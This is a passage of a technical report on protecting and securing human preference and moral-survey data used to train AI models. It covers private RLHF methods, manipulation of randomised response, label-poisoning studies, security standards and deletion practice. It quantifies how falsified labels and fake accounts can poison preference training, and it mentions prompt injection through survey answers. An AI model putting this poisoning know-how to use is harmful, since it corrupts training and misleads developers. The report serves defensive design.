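*Towards User-level Private Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (Zhang, Lei and colleagues, 2025) protects all of one person's labels together. With randomised response and a fixed number of people, the paper's limit on the error grows with the square root of the number of labels each person gives, so collecting more labels from the same people weakens the guarantee. The paper's own method averages the changes that each person's labels would make to the model, removes people whose averages lie far from most of the others, and adds only as much noise as the remaining group needs. The limit on this method's error shrinks as people give more labels.

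In one test, Google's Gemma 2 2B was trained to summarise Reddit posts using 50 labels from each of 1,800 users. GPT-4 compared its summaries with those it wrote before preference training. At ε = 3, the trained model won only 39% of the comparisons, so private training had made it worse. At ε = 8, it won 63%. The method was therefore useful only at ε = 8, where the formal limit lets an observer's odds change by a factor of nearly 3,000.

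The removal step is also a problem for value data. The method always drops a person from a training step if fewer than half of the people sampled for that step have similar averages. This may be harmless when people judge summaries, but in a moral survey, a consistent minority of 30% could fall outside the main group and lose its influence on the model, depending on how strictly the developer defines similarity.

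Cho and Sun protect the whole record, including the prompt, but add noise only while training the reward model. A public chatbot then writes several candidate answers, and the private reward model picks the best. Choosing answers this way does not reduce privacy any further, because no later step uses the participants' data. Under differential privacy, processing a protected result cannot weaken the guarantee unless the processing uses the original data again.

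Cho and Sun trained only a small final layer of the reward model, using 32,000 HH pairs. It agreed with 58.9% of the human labels in a separate test at ε = 0.5 and 59.7% at ε = 2. Since relaxing the privacy guarantee helped so little, the small trainable layer was probably a bigger obstacle than the noise. Two methods that add noise while training the chatbot itself scored 52% to 53%, close to guessing. However, Cho and Sun used their reward model's scores to judge their own method and the probability the chatbot gave to each answer to judge the other two, so the size of the advantage is uncertain.

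The approach is also limited to choosing among responses the public chatbot writes. In one example, a user asked for an executive's phone number. The reward model picked a response with an invented number when there were two or four candidate responses, and a refusal when there were eight or more.

Gao and Yang take the same idea further by generating synthetic preference pairs under a differential privacy guarantee. The previous section described how well those pairs resisted a membership test. The property that protects Cho and Sun's later steps also lets a collector share the pairs or train on them repeatedly without increasing ε. But a strict guarantee limits the effect of each participant, so a view that only three or four people hold will leave almost no trace in the synthetic data. Researchers who want to study rare moral positions would need access to the real answers.

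### Messages that skip the noise

In randomised response, the randomiser runs on a device the participant controls. She can modify the app or write a program that always sends yes. The collector cannot detect this from her message, because every device that follows the protocol sometimes sends yes too.

If q is the share of messages that are yes, the collector's estimate is

1/2 + c × (q − 1/2).

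Changing k of n messages from no to yes raises q by k/n and the estimate by c × k/n. The table shows this for the assisted-dying question, with 10,000 participants, 70% of whom favour it.

| Privacy level | True answers sent | c | Standard error | Effect of changing 100 messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No noise | 100% | 1 | 0.46 points | 1 point |
| ε = 1 | 73.1% | 2.16 | 1.1 points | 2.2 points |
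| ε = 0.5 | 62.2% | 4.08 | 2.0 points | 4.1 points |
| ε = 0.1 | 52.5% | 20.0 | 10.0 points | 20.0 points |

At ε = 0.1, an attacker who controls 1% of the messages (100 of 10,000) can move a result of 70% up to 90% or down to 50%. The shift is about twice the standard error at every privacy level, so stronger privacy makes the manipulation larger but no easier to notice.

A bigger survey reduces the random error but not necessarily the effect of manipulation. At ε = 0.5, the collector would need about 197,000 participants to bring the standard error back to 0.46 points. If an attacker still controlled 1% of the messages, the estimate would still be off by 4.1 points, or about nine standard errors, so the collector would be confident in a wrong answer. If the attacker could change only the original 100 messages, the shift would fall to 0.2 points. Defences against fake accounts therefore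 matter more in a private survey than in an ordinary one.

An attacker who bribes participants gains somewhat less than the table suggests. If 100 people who would have answered no are paid to type yes into an unmodified app, the estimate moves by 1 point on average, as it would without noise. If they bypass the randomiser and send yes directly, it moves by 2.5 points at ε = 0.5 and by 10.5 points at ε = 0.1. These shifts are smaller than the table's because some of their devices would have sent yes by chance anyway, about 38 of them at ε = 0.5. To get the full effect in the table, the attacker must change 100 messages from no to yes after randomisation, for example in transit or in the database.

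The noise makes close results easier to reverse. In the earlier poll of 1,500 people with a 2-point lead, an attacker had to alter 16 stored answers. With randomised response at ε = 0.5, altering four messages would erase the same lead. However, the standard error would be more than 5 points, so the poll could not show who was ahead even if everyone were honest.

### The limit on every local method

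A cleverer form of local privacy cannot remove the factor c. Cheu, Smith and Ullman (2019), in *Manipulation Attacks in Local Differential Privacy*, prove this for any ε-private method in which participants send their messages without reacting to one another. They code the two possible answers as −1 and +1, and assume at least 931 participants, n, of whom at most an eighth, m, are dishonest. There is then always a situation, either an honest population or one under attack, in which the estimate of the average is wrong by at least

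c × ( m/(2n) + √(ln 6 / (2n)) )

with a probability of at least 1/78.

For the survey, with 100 dishonest participants and ε = 0.5, this error is 0.059 on the scale from −1 to +1, or about 3 percentage points. The theorem guarantees only a 1-in-78 chance of failure, which is weak. Its form is more useful. Because c multiplies both the error from manipulation and the error from chance, a method that avoided the extra manipulation would have to lose accuracy when everyone was honest.

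The proof has two steps. First, any private way of sending a yes-or-no answer is equivalent to applying randomised response and then processing the result, so an attack on randomised response can be adapted to any other method. Second, an attacker picks m participants at random and has them all send +1. The resulting messages look so much like those from an honest population with a higher average that no test can reliably tell the two apart, so a filter that examines only the messages cannot solve the problem.

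Questions with many possible answers are more vulnerable still. When n participants each choose one of d options, Cheu and colleagues show that m dishonest participants can distort the overall distribution by roughly m√d/(εn). For example, if people choose their most important moral concern from a list of 100, with ε = 0.5 and 1% of participants cheating, the distortion can be about 0.2. If the cheaters only lie about their choice, it can be about 0.01. These figures leave out constants and minor factors, so they show only the scale of the problem.

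In one simple design, each device sends a separate randomised bit for every option. With d options, this makes the possible distortion about √d times worse than necessary, or about ten times worse for 100 options. The most resistant designs use shared random numbers to compress each message to a single bit, so a dishonest participant has less to falsify.

Cao and colleagues studied attackers who want to promote particular options. An honest participant supports one option, although noise may add others to her message. A fake participant can send a message that supports many of the attacker's options at once. In experiments on three datasets, fake participants making up 5% of the total pushed ten randomly chosen options into the 15 that the collector identified as most popular. Cao and colleagues also proved that a smaller ε increases the attacker's gain for the methods they studied.

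Their defences worked unevenly. Under one method, the collector could identify almost all the fake users because their messages supported the same unusual combination of items. Under another, the attack raised the combined estimated share of ten items by 43 percentage points even after the collector searched for fake users and forced the shares to add up to 100%. Cao and colleagues also report that attackers can buy phone-verified Google accounts on the black market for 3 to 50 cents each.

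### False labels before and after the noise

The same problem arises when a developer trains on randomised labels. *A Unified Theoretical Analysis of Private and Robust Offline Alignment* (Zhou, Wu and Orabona, 2025) compares attacks that falsify labels before randomisation with attacks that falsify them afterwards. The first kind includes an annotator lying to an app that randomises correctly, and the second includes an annotator bypassing the app or someone editing the stored labels.

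Their limits on training error differ only in the part caused by false labels, which is c times larger when the attacker acts after the noise is applied. As in the survey, this is because the training formula magnifies every label to compensate for the noise, including false labels that the noise was never applied to. The part caused by false labels also doesn't shrink as the dataset grows, whereas the part caused by random noise does.

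The comparison assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of known features, or takes an equivalent form for DPO. It also compares upper bounds on the error, so the real difference could be smaller. Zhou and colleagues expect the full factor c to be unavoidable when the data cover every feature well, and suspect that √c may be achievable otherwise, but they have not proved either.

They also tested a small language model, GPT-2 Large, for which the assumptions do not hold. GPT-4o wrote 1,697 financial scenarios, each with a cautious and a risky answer, and the cautious answer was always the preferred one in the correct labels. The researchers falsified 10% of the labels, either before or after adding noise, and trained the model with a corrected form of DPO. Another model judged how often the trained model's answers were better than those from before preference training.

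| Privacy level | False labels added before the noise | False labels added after the noise |
|---|---|---|
| ε = 1 | 69.6% ± 5.1 | 65.4% ± 5.0 |
| ε = 0.5 | 64.4% ± 2.8 | 58.6% ± 2.6 |

The ± figures are standard deviations over five runs. The difference at ε = 1 is smaller than the variation between runs, so it is weak evidence alone. The result at ε = 0.5 is clearer, and the gap widens with stronger privacy, as expected from the theory. This is partly because a randomiser at ε = 0.5 flips 38% of labels, so if the attacker acts first, it turns 38% of the attacker's false labels back into true ones. In total, about 40% of labels end up wrong if the attacker acts first and 44% if the attacker acts last.

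PrivDPO avoids the harder case if the developer receives labels without noise and adds the noise during training. A lying annotator then has no more influence on average than she would without differential privacy. But the developer holds every original label until training ends, and perhaps afterwards.

### Keeping the noise away from attackers

The simplest way to remove the factor c is to let a trusted collector add the noise. One hundred false answers then move the assisted-dying result by 1 point, whatever value of ε the collector chooses for publication. The collector can also inspect individual answers for signs of fraud. But participants must trust it to keep the raw answers safe, not to misuse them and to add the noise correctly. Central privacy limits what a published total or model reveals, but it would not have stopped any of the break-ins and court orders described earlier.

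*Software attestation* keeps the noise on the participant's device but tries to prevent tampering. A security chip signs a statement that the device is running the approved app, and the collector rejects messages without a valid signature. Participants can still lie to the app, but the lie goes through the randomiser and so has no more influence than any other answer. The collector must trust the chip's manufacturer and assume that participants can't break into their own devices, even with unlimited time to examine them. Participants must trust that the approved app adds the noise, which outsiders can check if the collector publishes the code. Attestation would also exclude people with old or modified phones and would be hard to apply to a survey on an ordinary web page.

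Cheu and colleagues recommend a check of this kind where manipulation is a concern. They also point to earlier cryptographic versions of randomised response that force each participant to draw the random number honestly, so a collector doesn't have to rely on a chip.

*Shuffling* reduces the noise each device must add. Devices encrypt their messages so that only the collector can read them, then send them through a separate service that removes identifying details and mixes up their order. The collector can count the yes answers but can't tell who sent them. At ε = 3, each device flips 4.7% of answers. Across 10,000 participants, these flips make the count vary randomly by about 21, while one person's true answer changes it by 0.9 on average. Each person's answer is therefore well hidden in the total, yet c is only 1.1, so changing 100 messages moves the estimate by 1.1 points.

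This protection depends on the shuffling service not sharing its records with the collector. If they cooperate, each participant has only her own device's guarantee of ε = 3, which could let an observer's certainty rise from 50% to 95%. She also relies on the other participants to add noise. An attacker who runs most of the accounts can subtract their messages, which leaves much less noise to hide the honest participants' answers. Each answer must also be sent separately, because if all 50 answers from one person arrive together, their pattern could identify her even without a name.

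*Secure multiparty computation* lets several organisations calculate a total without any of them seeing the individual answers. With two servers, a participant's device can represent yes as 1 and split it into two random-looking numbers, such as 62,413 and 37,588, which add up to 1 once the servers discard multiples of 100,000. Each server receives one number from every participant and adds them up. The servers then combine their sums to get the number of yes answers. If each server adds its own central noise to its sum before they are combined, the published total stays private even when one server reveals the noise it used. At ε = 0.5, the combined noise has a standard deviation of only about 0.04 percentage points.

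Participants must trust the two servers not to pool the numbers they receive. This trust is more reasonable if different organisations run the servers, preferably in different countries, so that one thief or court order cannot easily reach both. The collector must also trust each server to add correctly, unless the system includes proofs of correct calculation. Without a further check, a dishonest participant could cast 500 votes by submitting numbers that add up to 500. Cryptographers have designed proofs that a hidden number is either 0 or 1, which would limit 100 dishonest participants to a shift of 1 point.

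These proofs show that an answer is valid, but not that it is sincere or that it comes from a separate person. Hiding the answers also stops the collector from looking for accounts that vote alike or always say yes, so the collector has to rely more on checks at sign-up. The method works well for totals but is harder to use for written reasons, because somebody usually has to read them, and training a large language model on hidden text would take far more computing power than ordinary training. In a moral survey, this method could therefore count the yes-or-no answers, but the written reasons might still need a trusted collector.

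## Security practice for a value-data system

Security standards, data protection law and the practices of survey agencies cover most of what a collector needs to do, but none of the main documents deals specifically with value data. Some of their advice also assumes that every record has a correct version, which moral judgements lack.

### Standards, guidance and law

The common vocabulary for attacks on machine learning comes from *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). It sorts attacks by the stage of a model's life at which they happen and by the attacker's goals, abilities and knowledge, and it lists known defences. The latest edition is AI 100-2 E2025, published in March 2025.

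NIST publishes SP 800-53, a catalogue of over 1,000 controls from which US federal agencies choose their safeguards, and is preparing *overlays* that adapt the catalogue to AI. According to NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*, the project took that name in October 2026 because an executive order told agencies to write "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence". In a January outline, NIST (2026) planned to issue the first drafts by the end of June and final versions in 2027, but on 20 October the project page still had only the outline. The proposed controls include event logs, records of where data came from, and limits on personal information in training data. The outline's two examples are predicting machine failures and screening job applicants, and none of the planned overlays is about collecting people's judgements.

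The US National Security Agency and partner agencies in America, Australia, New Zealand and Britain recommend ten practices in *AI Data Security* (2025), which explicitly mentions RLHF data. They also advise developers to protect user feedback as carefully as training data, which would cover ratings from a thumbs-up button.

Two of the agencies' recommendations could do harm in a moral survey. The first is that developers remove statistically unusual records before training, which would delete sincere minority views. The second is to treat gradual change as a sign of natural drift and sudden change as a sign of attack. But opinions on assisted dying might shift suddenly after a court ruling, and a patient attacker could add false labels slowly.

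OWASP, a non-profit foundation for software security, ranks the risks to applications built on language models. Its August 2026 list puts disclosure of sensitive information second and data and model poisoning fifth, according to SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications*. Poisoning was fourth the year before, when OWASP's *LLM04:2025 Data and Model Poisoning* (2025) advised developers to vet data vendors, track where data came from and keep versions of every dataset.

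OWASP (2026) tested its experts' views against thousands of real incidents, but did not rank risks by incident count alone. The top risk is prompt injection, in which text that a model reads changes its behaviour. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* (2026) reports that it would not make the top ten by incidents alone. OWASP attributes this to developers working hard to prevent it, so that few successful attacks reach the public record.

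Version 2026.07 of *ATLAS* (2020), the research organisation MITRE's catalogue of attack techniques, has an entry that covers attackers changing the labels an outside labelling service produces. MITRE rates the entry "Realized", meaning that attackers have used the technique in real incidents. But the entry also covers tampered public datasets and malware hidden in data, so the rating does not show that anyone has falsified preference labels.

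Suppliers often show customers a certificate for ISO/IEC 27001, the international standard for managing information security. The current edition is ISO/IEC (2022), and its only listed amendment, ISO/IEC (2024), concerns climate change. The standard requires an organisation to assess and treat its risks and to keep improving how it manages them. A companion standard, 27701, does the same for personal information. Its new edition, ISO/IEC (2025), no longer requires an organisation to have a 27001 system, as DNV's *Updated version of ISO/IEC 27701 standard released* (2025) explains. A collector should therefore ask a supplier for both certificates and check which services they cover, though neither certificate shows that the supplier's labellers answered sincerely.

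European law requires some of these practices. Article 32 of the GDPR requires security that matches the risk, and gives encryption and pseudonymisation as examples. Article 35 requires an impact assessment before any processing that is likely to create a high risk, including large-scale use of special-category data. In the assessment, the collector must describe and justify the processing and set out the risks and safeguards. A survey that asks 10,000 people about assisted dying would very probably need an impact assessment.

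### Older practice in survey research

Statistical agencies often keep detailed records in an *enclave*, a computer system where approved researchers can analyse data but not download them. Staff check every table before releasing it, and they have to compare it with earlier ones. Otherwise, a researcher could obtain the number of yes answers among 150 participants under 30, then the number for the same group without one person, and subtract to find that person's answer.

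Many agencies use the *Five Safes*, a framework that the UK's Office for National Statistics developed in the early 2000s, to decide who gets access to data. Its five questions are whether the project has a proper purpose, whether the researchers are trained and trustworthy, whether the setting prevents copying, how easily the data could identify people, and whether the outputs are safe to publish. Stricter controls in one area can make up for looser controls in another, so an enclave can hold transcripts that would be unsafe to post online.

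Culnane, Rubinstein and Watts argued in 2020 that the framework treats the risk of identification as fixed over time and does not favour strong technical protection. Wen and Li's interview tests support the first criticism, since newer models identified far more of the same people. A collector could address that criticism by repeating the assessment every year.

American researchers also have a legal defence, the Certificate of Confidentiality, which forbids them to hand over identifiable records in legal proceedings unless the participant consents. Since 2017, the National Institutes of Health (NIH) has automatically issued certificates for the research it funds, and other researchers can apply if their subject is related to health. A survey on assisted dying might qualify, but one on religious doubt probably would not. In 1973, under an earlier law of this kind, New York's highest court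 let a methadone clinic refuse to give police photographs of its patients in a murder case. A certificate would not bind a foreign court, and it does not prevent theft of the data.

### Two methods for listing threats

Before choosing controls, a team needs a list of what could go wrong, and two methods can help produce one. Loren Kohnfelder and Praerit Garg devised STRIDE at Microsoft in 1999 to find security threats, and researchers at KU Leuven later created LINDDUN to find privacy threats. With either method, the team draws a diagram of where data enter, move and are stored, then checks each part against the method's threat categories. The table shows both methods applied to the survey of 10,000.

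| Method | Threat | Example in the survey |
|---|---|---|
| STRIDE | Spoofing | One person answers under many identities |
| STRIDE | Tampering | An employee changes stored answers from no to yes |
| STRIDE | Repudiation | The employee denies it, and no log shows who made the change |
| STRIDE | Information disclosure | A thief copies the answers |
| STRIDE | Denial of service | Junk traffic blocks the survey site on its last day |
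| STRIDE | Elevation of privilege | An account that could only read answers gains the power to edit them |
| LINDDUN | Linking | The same code appears in two surveys, so an outsider can join them |
| LINDDUN | Identifying | A neighbour recognises a paragraph about a father's death |
| LINDDUN | Non-repudiation | A record proves how a participant answered, so she cannot deny it |
| LINDDUN | Detecting | Her employer's network shows that she visited the survey site |
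| LINDDUN | Data disclosure | The collector sends an outside AI model her age and region along with her paragraph |
| LINDDUN | Unawareness | She does not know that her answers will train a chatbot |
| LINDDUN | Non-compliance | The collector keeps IP addresses longer than it promised |

STRIDE classes plausible deniability as a threat, whereas LINDDUN classes the lack of it as one. A collector can satisfy both by treating staff and participants differently. It should record each employee's changes under that employee's own name, but should not ask participants to sign their answers digitally, because a signed answer would be convincing evidence against them if it leaked.

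STRIDE also has no category that naturally fits a participant who lies from her own account. She isn't pretending to be someone else, and she has permission to submit the answer. A team that relied on STRIDE alone could protect its database well but overlook most of the poisoning attacks described earlier. It should also go through the poisoning entries in ATLAS.

### Collecting less and separating identities

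The easiest control is to leave out questions whose answers nobody will use. The survey needs each participant's age band to fill its quotas, but it doesn't need a date of birth. If participants' ages are spread evenly over 60 years, about 63% of the 10,000 will have a birth date that no other participant shares, and any colleague may know that date. With ten-year age bands, each person would share a band with nearly 1,700 others. Likewise, the collector can request written reasons only for the questions where analysts will read them.

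The collector can then divide the remaining data into two databases. One holds names, email addresses and payment details, and the other holds answers under random codes. A third file, the link table, shows which code belongs to which person. The collector encrypts this table with a key that the analysts don't have, and destroys the table once everyone has received payment and the withdrawal period has ended. The payment system needs only a record that someone finished the survey.

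The codes must be random. Some systems instead make them by putting each email address through a *hash function*, which turns any text into a short string that nobody can directly turn back into the original. But anyone with a list of email addresses can put them through the same function and look for matches.

If names are stored separately from answers, a thief who takes only the answers still has to work out whose they are. As an earlier section showed, a pattern of 50 answers can be enough for someone who knows the participant to identify them, so separation mainly protects people from strangers. It would have helped in the Deep Root leak, where files with names were stored beside the coded scores.

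Separation can also affect what the law requires of others, since under the SRB ruling coded data may not be personal data for every recipient. In October 2026 EU governments rejected the Commission's new definition of personal data and proposed an article on coded data instead. The exception covers only independent recipients, not suppliers that process the data on the collector's behalf, according to Lewis Silkin's *Digital Rulebook* (2026). The law would therefore still cover coded answers given to a labelling company under contract. Talks with the European Parliament begin only once its members have agreed a position, according to The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns*.

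### Access and logs

Under the rule of *least privilege*, each person and program gets only the access that their task requires. In the survey, the person who pays participants sees names but no answers. An analyst who counts votes sees the 50 columns of answers but no written reasons. The AI classifier, which sorts one paragraph at a time into fixed categories, has no access to the internet or the database. This restriction follows OWASP's advice to assume that someone will eventually use prompt injection to get past the model's instructions, and to limit what the model can do when that happens.

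Logs show who opened or changed each record, and when. They should be kept on a separate machine where the database's administrators cannot edit them, so that a dishonest administrator cannot erase the evidence. They should contain record codes but not answers, because including answers would create another copy of the survey data.

A log helps only if somebody notices something odd in it. The thieves who took Uber's data from Fireworks AI used valid credentials, so no alert went off. Decoy records can catch some intruders of this kind. The collector adds, say, 20 invented participants, leaves them out of all results, and sets an alert for anyone who opens one. Someone who copies the whole database will trigger the alert, but someone who browses 100 random records has only an 18% chance of doing so, and an employee who looks up one acquaintance has almost none. Backups and routine analyses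 also read every record, so they need an exemption, which an attacker could exploit by taking over one of those programs.

### What encryption does not stop

The NSA and its partners recommend encrypting data in storage, in transit and during processing. Disk encryption, the most common form, protects the data on a stolen laptop or hard drive, but it doesn't stop someone with a stolen password, because the running database decrypts its contents for anyone who logs in.

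A better design encrypts each answer in the participant's browser with a public key. The private key needed to decrypt the answers stays on an analysis computer with no internet connection, so a thief who copies the server's database cannot read them. An attacker who keeps control of the server can alter the web page to capture new answers before they are encrypted, but still cannot read the old ones.

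The encryption also has to produce a different result each time it encrypts the same answer. If every yes became one scrambled text and every no became another, a thief would see only two values in the assisted-dying column, and anyone who knew the published 70–30 split could tell which one meant yes by counting them.

Encryption does not protect answers from an employee who is allowed to read them, or from a court that orders the collector to decrypt them.

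### Deletion dates

Deletion dates work best if the collector sets them before collection begins and a program enforces them. Different records need different dates. The collector could delete IP addresses after a week, identity documents as soon as someone has checked them, and the link table 60 days after the last payment. It could delete written reasons once analysts have classified them and a second person has checked a sample.

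Backups are the usual obstacle to deletion, as the Typeform leak showed. *Cryptographic erasure*, which the NSA and its partners list among their deletion methods, can help. The collector encrypts each month's records under a separate key and later destroys that key, which makes every copy unreadable, including those on old backup tapes. This works only if the backups don't also contain the key. Deletion also doesn't affect files that other people have downloaded or models already trained on the data.

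### Suppliers and software

A collector should list every supplier that can read its data, and the companies those suppliers use. Article 28 of the GDPR requires a contract that limits a supplier to the collector's instructions and makes it get permission before passing data on. The contract should also state when the supplier must delete its copies and how quickly it must report a break-in.

Software needs similar checks. A *lock file* lists the exact version and hash of each package a program uses, and the installer rejects anything that doesn't match. Either a lock file or a rule against installing versions less than a week old would have kept out the tampered versions of LiteLLM behind the Mercor breach. But a waiting period would also delay urgent security fixes, so somebody must be able to make exceptions.

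A dataset collected by someone else can change after publication. Some datasets contain web links instead of content, and an attacker who buys an expired web address can replace the linked content. The NSA and its partners report that an effective attack like this can cost as little as $60. If the publisher supplies a hash of each item, the collector can discard any item that no longer matches. The NSA and its partners also suggest requiring a certificate that a dataset contains no known compromised data, though such a certificate cannot rule out poisoned data that nobody has found.

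### Signed versions of a dataset

Hashes can also protect the collector's own labels after they arrive. Changing one answer in a file changes the file's hash. For each version of the dataset, the collector stores its hash with the previous version's hash and signs both with a private key kept away from the database. The NSA and its partners recommend that whoever makes a change sign it and add the new value as a new entry instead of replacing the old one.

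The training program checks the data file's signature before each run and stops if the check fails. If an intruder reverses enough labels on assisted dying to change the majority, the check fails, the collector compares the altered file with the last signed version, and training resumes from that version. A record of which version trained each model also shows whether a released chatbot needs retraining.

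An employee who holds the signing key could rewrite the whole history. To prevent this, the collector can send each new hash to an outsider, such as a university library, which learns nothing about the answers from it. If the collector also hashes individual answers, it must first add a long random number to each. Otherwise anyone who saw the hashes could hash "participant 412, question 7, yes" and check whether the result appeared among them.

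A signature cannot show that a label was sincere when it arrived.

### Releasing data and reporting a breach

Releasing data in stages limits irreversible mistakes. The collector could publish the totals first, then open an enclave, and release any text last. Waiting between stages gives outsiders time to find problems while most of the data are still private.

A breach plan should state who decides what to do, how the collector will reach participants and what it will tell them. Under the GDPR, a collector normally has 72 hours to notify the regulator, unless the breach is unlikely to put people at risk (Mondaq, *Europe's Digital Omnibus*). The EU governments' October position would extend this to 96 hours and require a report only when the risk is likely to be high. A leak of named people's views on euthanasia would probably meet the higher threshold too. In the United States, state laws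 often don't require notice when only opinions leak, so a collector there should promise notice in the consent form.

Once the collector deletes the link table, it can't tell whose answers a thief took. A separate list of email addresses would let it warn all participants, although the list would also reveal who took part. The collector should explain in the message which questions the leaked answers came from and whether names were attached. The subject line should be neutral, because a participant's husband or employer may see it first.

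### Threats, controls and remaining risks

The table includes defences from earlier sections alongside those described here.

| Threat | Control | Remaining risk |
|---|---|---|
| Thief uses a staff password | Second login step, least privilege | Malware uses a session that is already open |
| Employee looks up a participant | Separate identities, logs, decoys | One quiet look at a recognisable record |
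| Thief copies the database | Browser encryption, private key kept offline | Theft of the analysis computer |
| Supplier installs tampered software | Lock files, a delay before updates | Malicious code that stays hidden beyond the delay |
| Intruder changes stored labels | Signed versions, a check before training | A dishonest employee with the signing key |
| Real participants give false labels | Several raters, limits on each person's influence, robust training | A group whose labels look plausible |
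| One person runs many accounts | Random sampling or identity checks | Bought accounts, and a new store of identity records |
| A written answer contains instructions | A classifier limited to fixed categories | That answer ends up in the wrong category |
| Outsiders identify people in released data | Totals first, enclave, noise | Better AI models, and attackers who know the participant |
| A court demands the answers | Early deletion, a Certificate of Confidentiality | An order that arrives before the deletion date |

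### When deletion destroys evidence

Deleting records protects participants, but it can also destroy evidence of an attack. In their guidance, the NSA and its partners recommend a permanent ledger of every change, partly to help trace poisoned data, but also advise against storing suspicious data and accept that old material may have to be removed.

Suppose one operator gets 201 fake accounts into the survey, enough to reverse a 2-point lead among the 10,000 real participants. The collector deletes IP addresses, payment details and the link table on schedule. Three months later, a tester notices that the chatbot's position on one question seems odd. The answers still exist, but nobody can tell that 201 of them came through four internet connections, with the payments going to three bank accounts.

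The collector could preserve the evidence by keeping everything for as long as the chatbot is in use, but this would expose 10,000 people's data to theft and court orders for years because of an attack that may never happen.

The collector could instead look for duplicates before the deletion date and keep only the result. It would give accounts that shared a bank account or connection the same random group number, then delete the addresses. A group of two might reveal a married couple, so only groups of, say, six or more should get a number. For groups that look suspicious, the collector could keep the original evidence for another six months under a separate key. These groups would include some honest people, such as students on one university network, and their details would be at risk for longer than other participants' details.

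Because everyone in the survey judges the same 50 pairs, the collector can also keep totals instead of individual answers. If it recruits people in 20 batches, it can save the yes and no totals for each pair in each batch, 2,000 numbers in all, and delete every individual answer. It can still retrain the chatbot from these totals. If all 201 fakes joined in one batch of about 510, removing that batch would also discard 309 honest participants, about 3% of all honest participants. If the operator spread the fakes evenly, with about ten in each batch, the totals would not help the collector remove them.

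The ledger can stay permanent even when answers are deleted, provided it holds only a hash of each answer combined with its own random number. Once the collector deletes the answer and the number, the hash no longer reveals anything, but an auditor can still confirm that the remaining records are unchanged and see when the others were deleted.

For a survey on contested moral questions, checking the answers early and then deleting them seems better than storing them for long, since a leak is permanent and the collector can repeat a corrupted survey. The choice is harder for feedback on private chats. Each conversation is different, so totals can't replace the individual records, and a user who writes about her illness has more to lose from a leak than a survey participant who clicks yes. A developer could test each batch of feedback for poisoning as it arrives, and base the deletion date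 on how long those tests take.

### Which controls have evidence behind them

Some of the best evidence is for the second login step. Microsoft researchers estimated in 2023 that it cut the risk of a break-in to business accounts by 99.2%, and by 98.6% for accounts whose passwords had already leaked. Microsoft sells the product they studied, but even a much smaller effect would justify such a cheap control. Lock files stopped the attack on LiteLLM's users, though this is a single incident, reported by LiteLLM itself.

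Masking names, a routine step before releasing data, still left most people identifiable in Wen and Li's tests. Encryption and differential privacy offer mathematical guarantees, but encryption protects the data only if the keys stay secret, and differential privacy only if the collector adds the noise correctly.

Least privilege, access logs, impact assessments, ISO certificates and the Five Safes rest mainly on convention. Hardly any research compares leak rates between collectors that use them and similar collectors that don't. There are still good reasons for some safeguards. Someone who steals coded answers without the link table clearly has less than someone who steals both, and nobody can steal a record that no longer exists. The benefit of a certificate or a completed assessment form is much less clear, since an organisation can do the paperwork carefully and still leave its storage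 open.

There is also little evidence that filters remove poisoned data from training sets. The NSA and its partners describe this filtering as best-effort for large general models and consider it impractical to prescribe precise methods.

### Where a small team should start

A team of four university researchers with a commercial survey tool and no security staff should first shorten the questionnaire and draw a diagram of where the data go. This takes an afternoon and makes the rest of the work easier. They should then turn on the second login step for the survey tool, their email and their file storage. Email matters most, because whoever controls it can usually reset the other passwords.

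Researchers should let the recruitment platform handle names and payments, so that they receive only participant codes. These codes often stay the same across studies, so the researchers should replace them with random ones once payment is complete. They should turn off IP address recording unless they need the addresses to find duplicates. They can keep the answers on one encrypted computer with one encrypted backup. If they email a hash of the final file to a colleague outside the project, they can check later whether anyone has changed the file.

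Legal preparation has to come before recruitment. In Europe, the university's data protection officer can help with the impact assessment. In the United States, the team should ask early whether the NIH will issue a certificate. Everywhere, the consent form should state the deletion dates, who will receive the data and whether the answers will train an AI model. It shouldn't promise anonymity if the team plans to publish written reasons.

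The researchers don't need ISO certification, secure multiparty computation or their own enclave. If others want the individual answers, an established survey archive can usually provide restricted access. Until they arrange this, the researchers can publish the totals and keep the paragraphs private.
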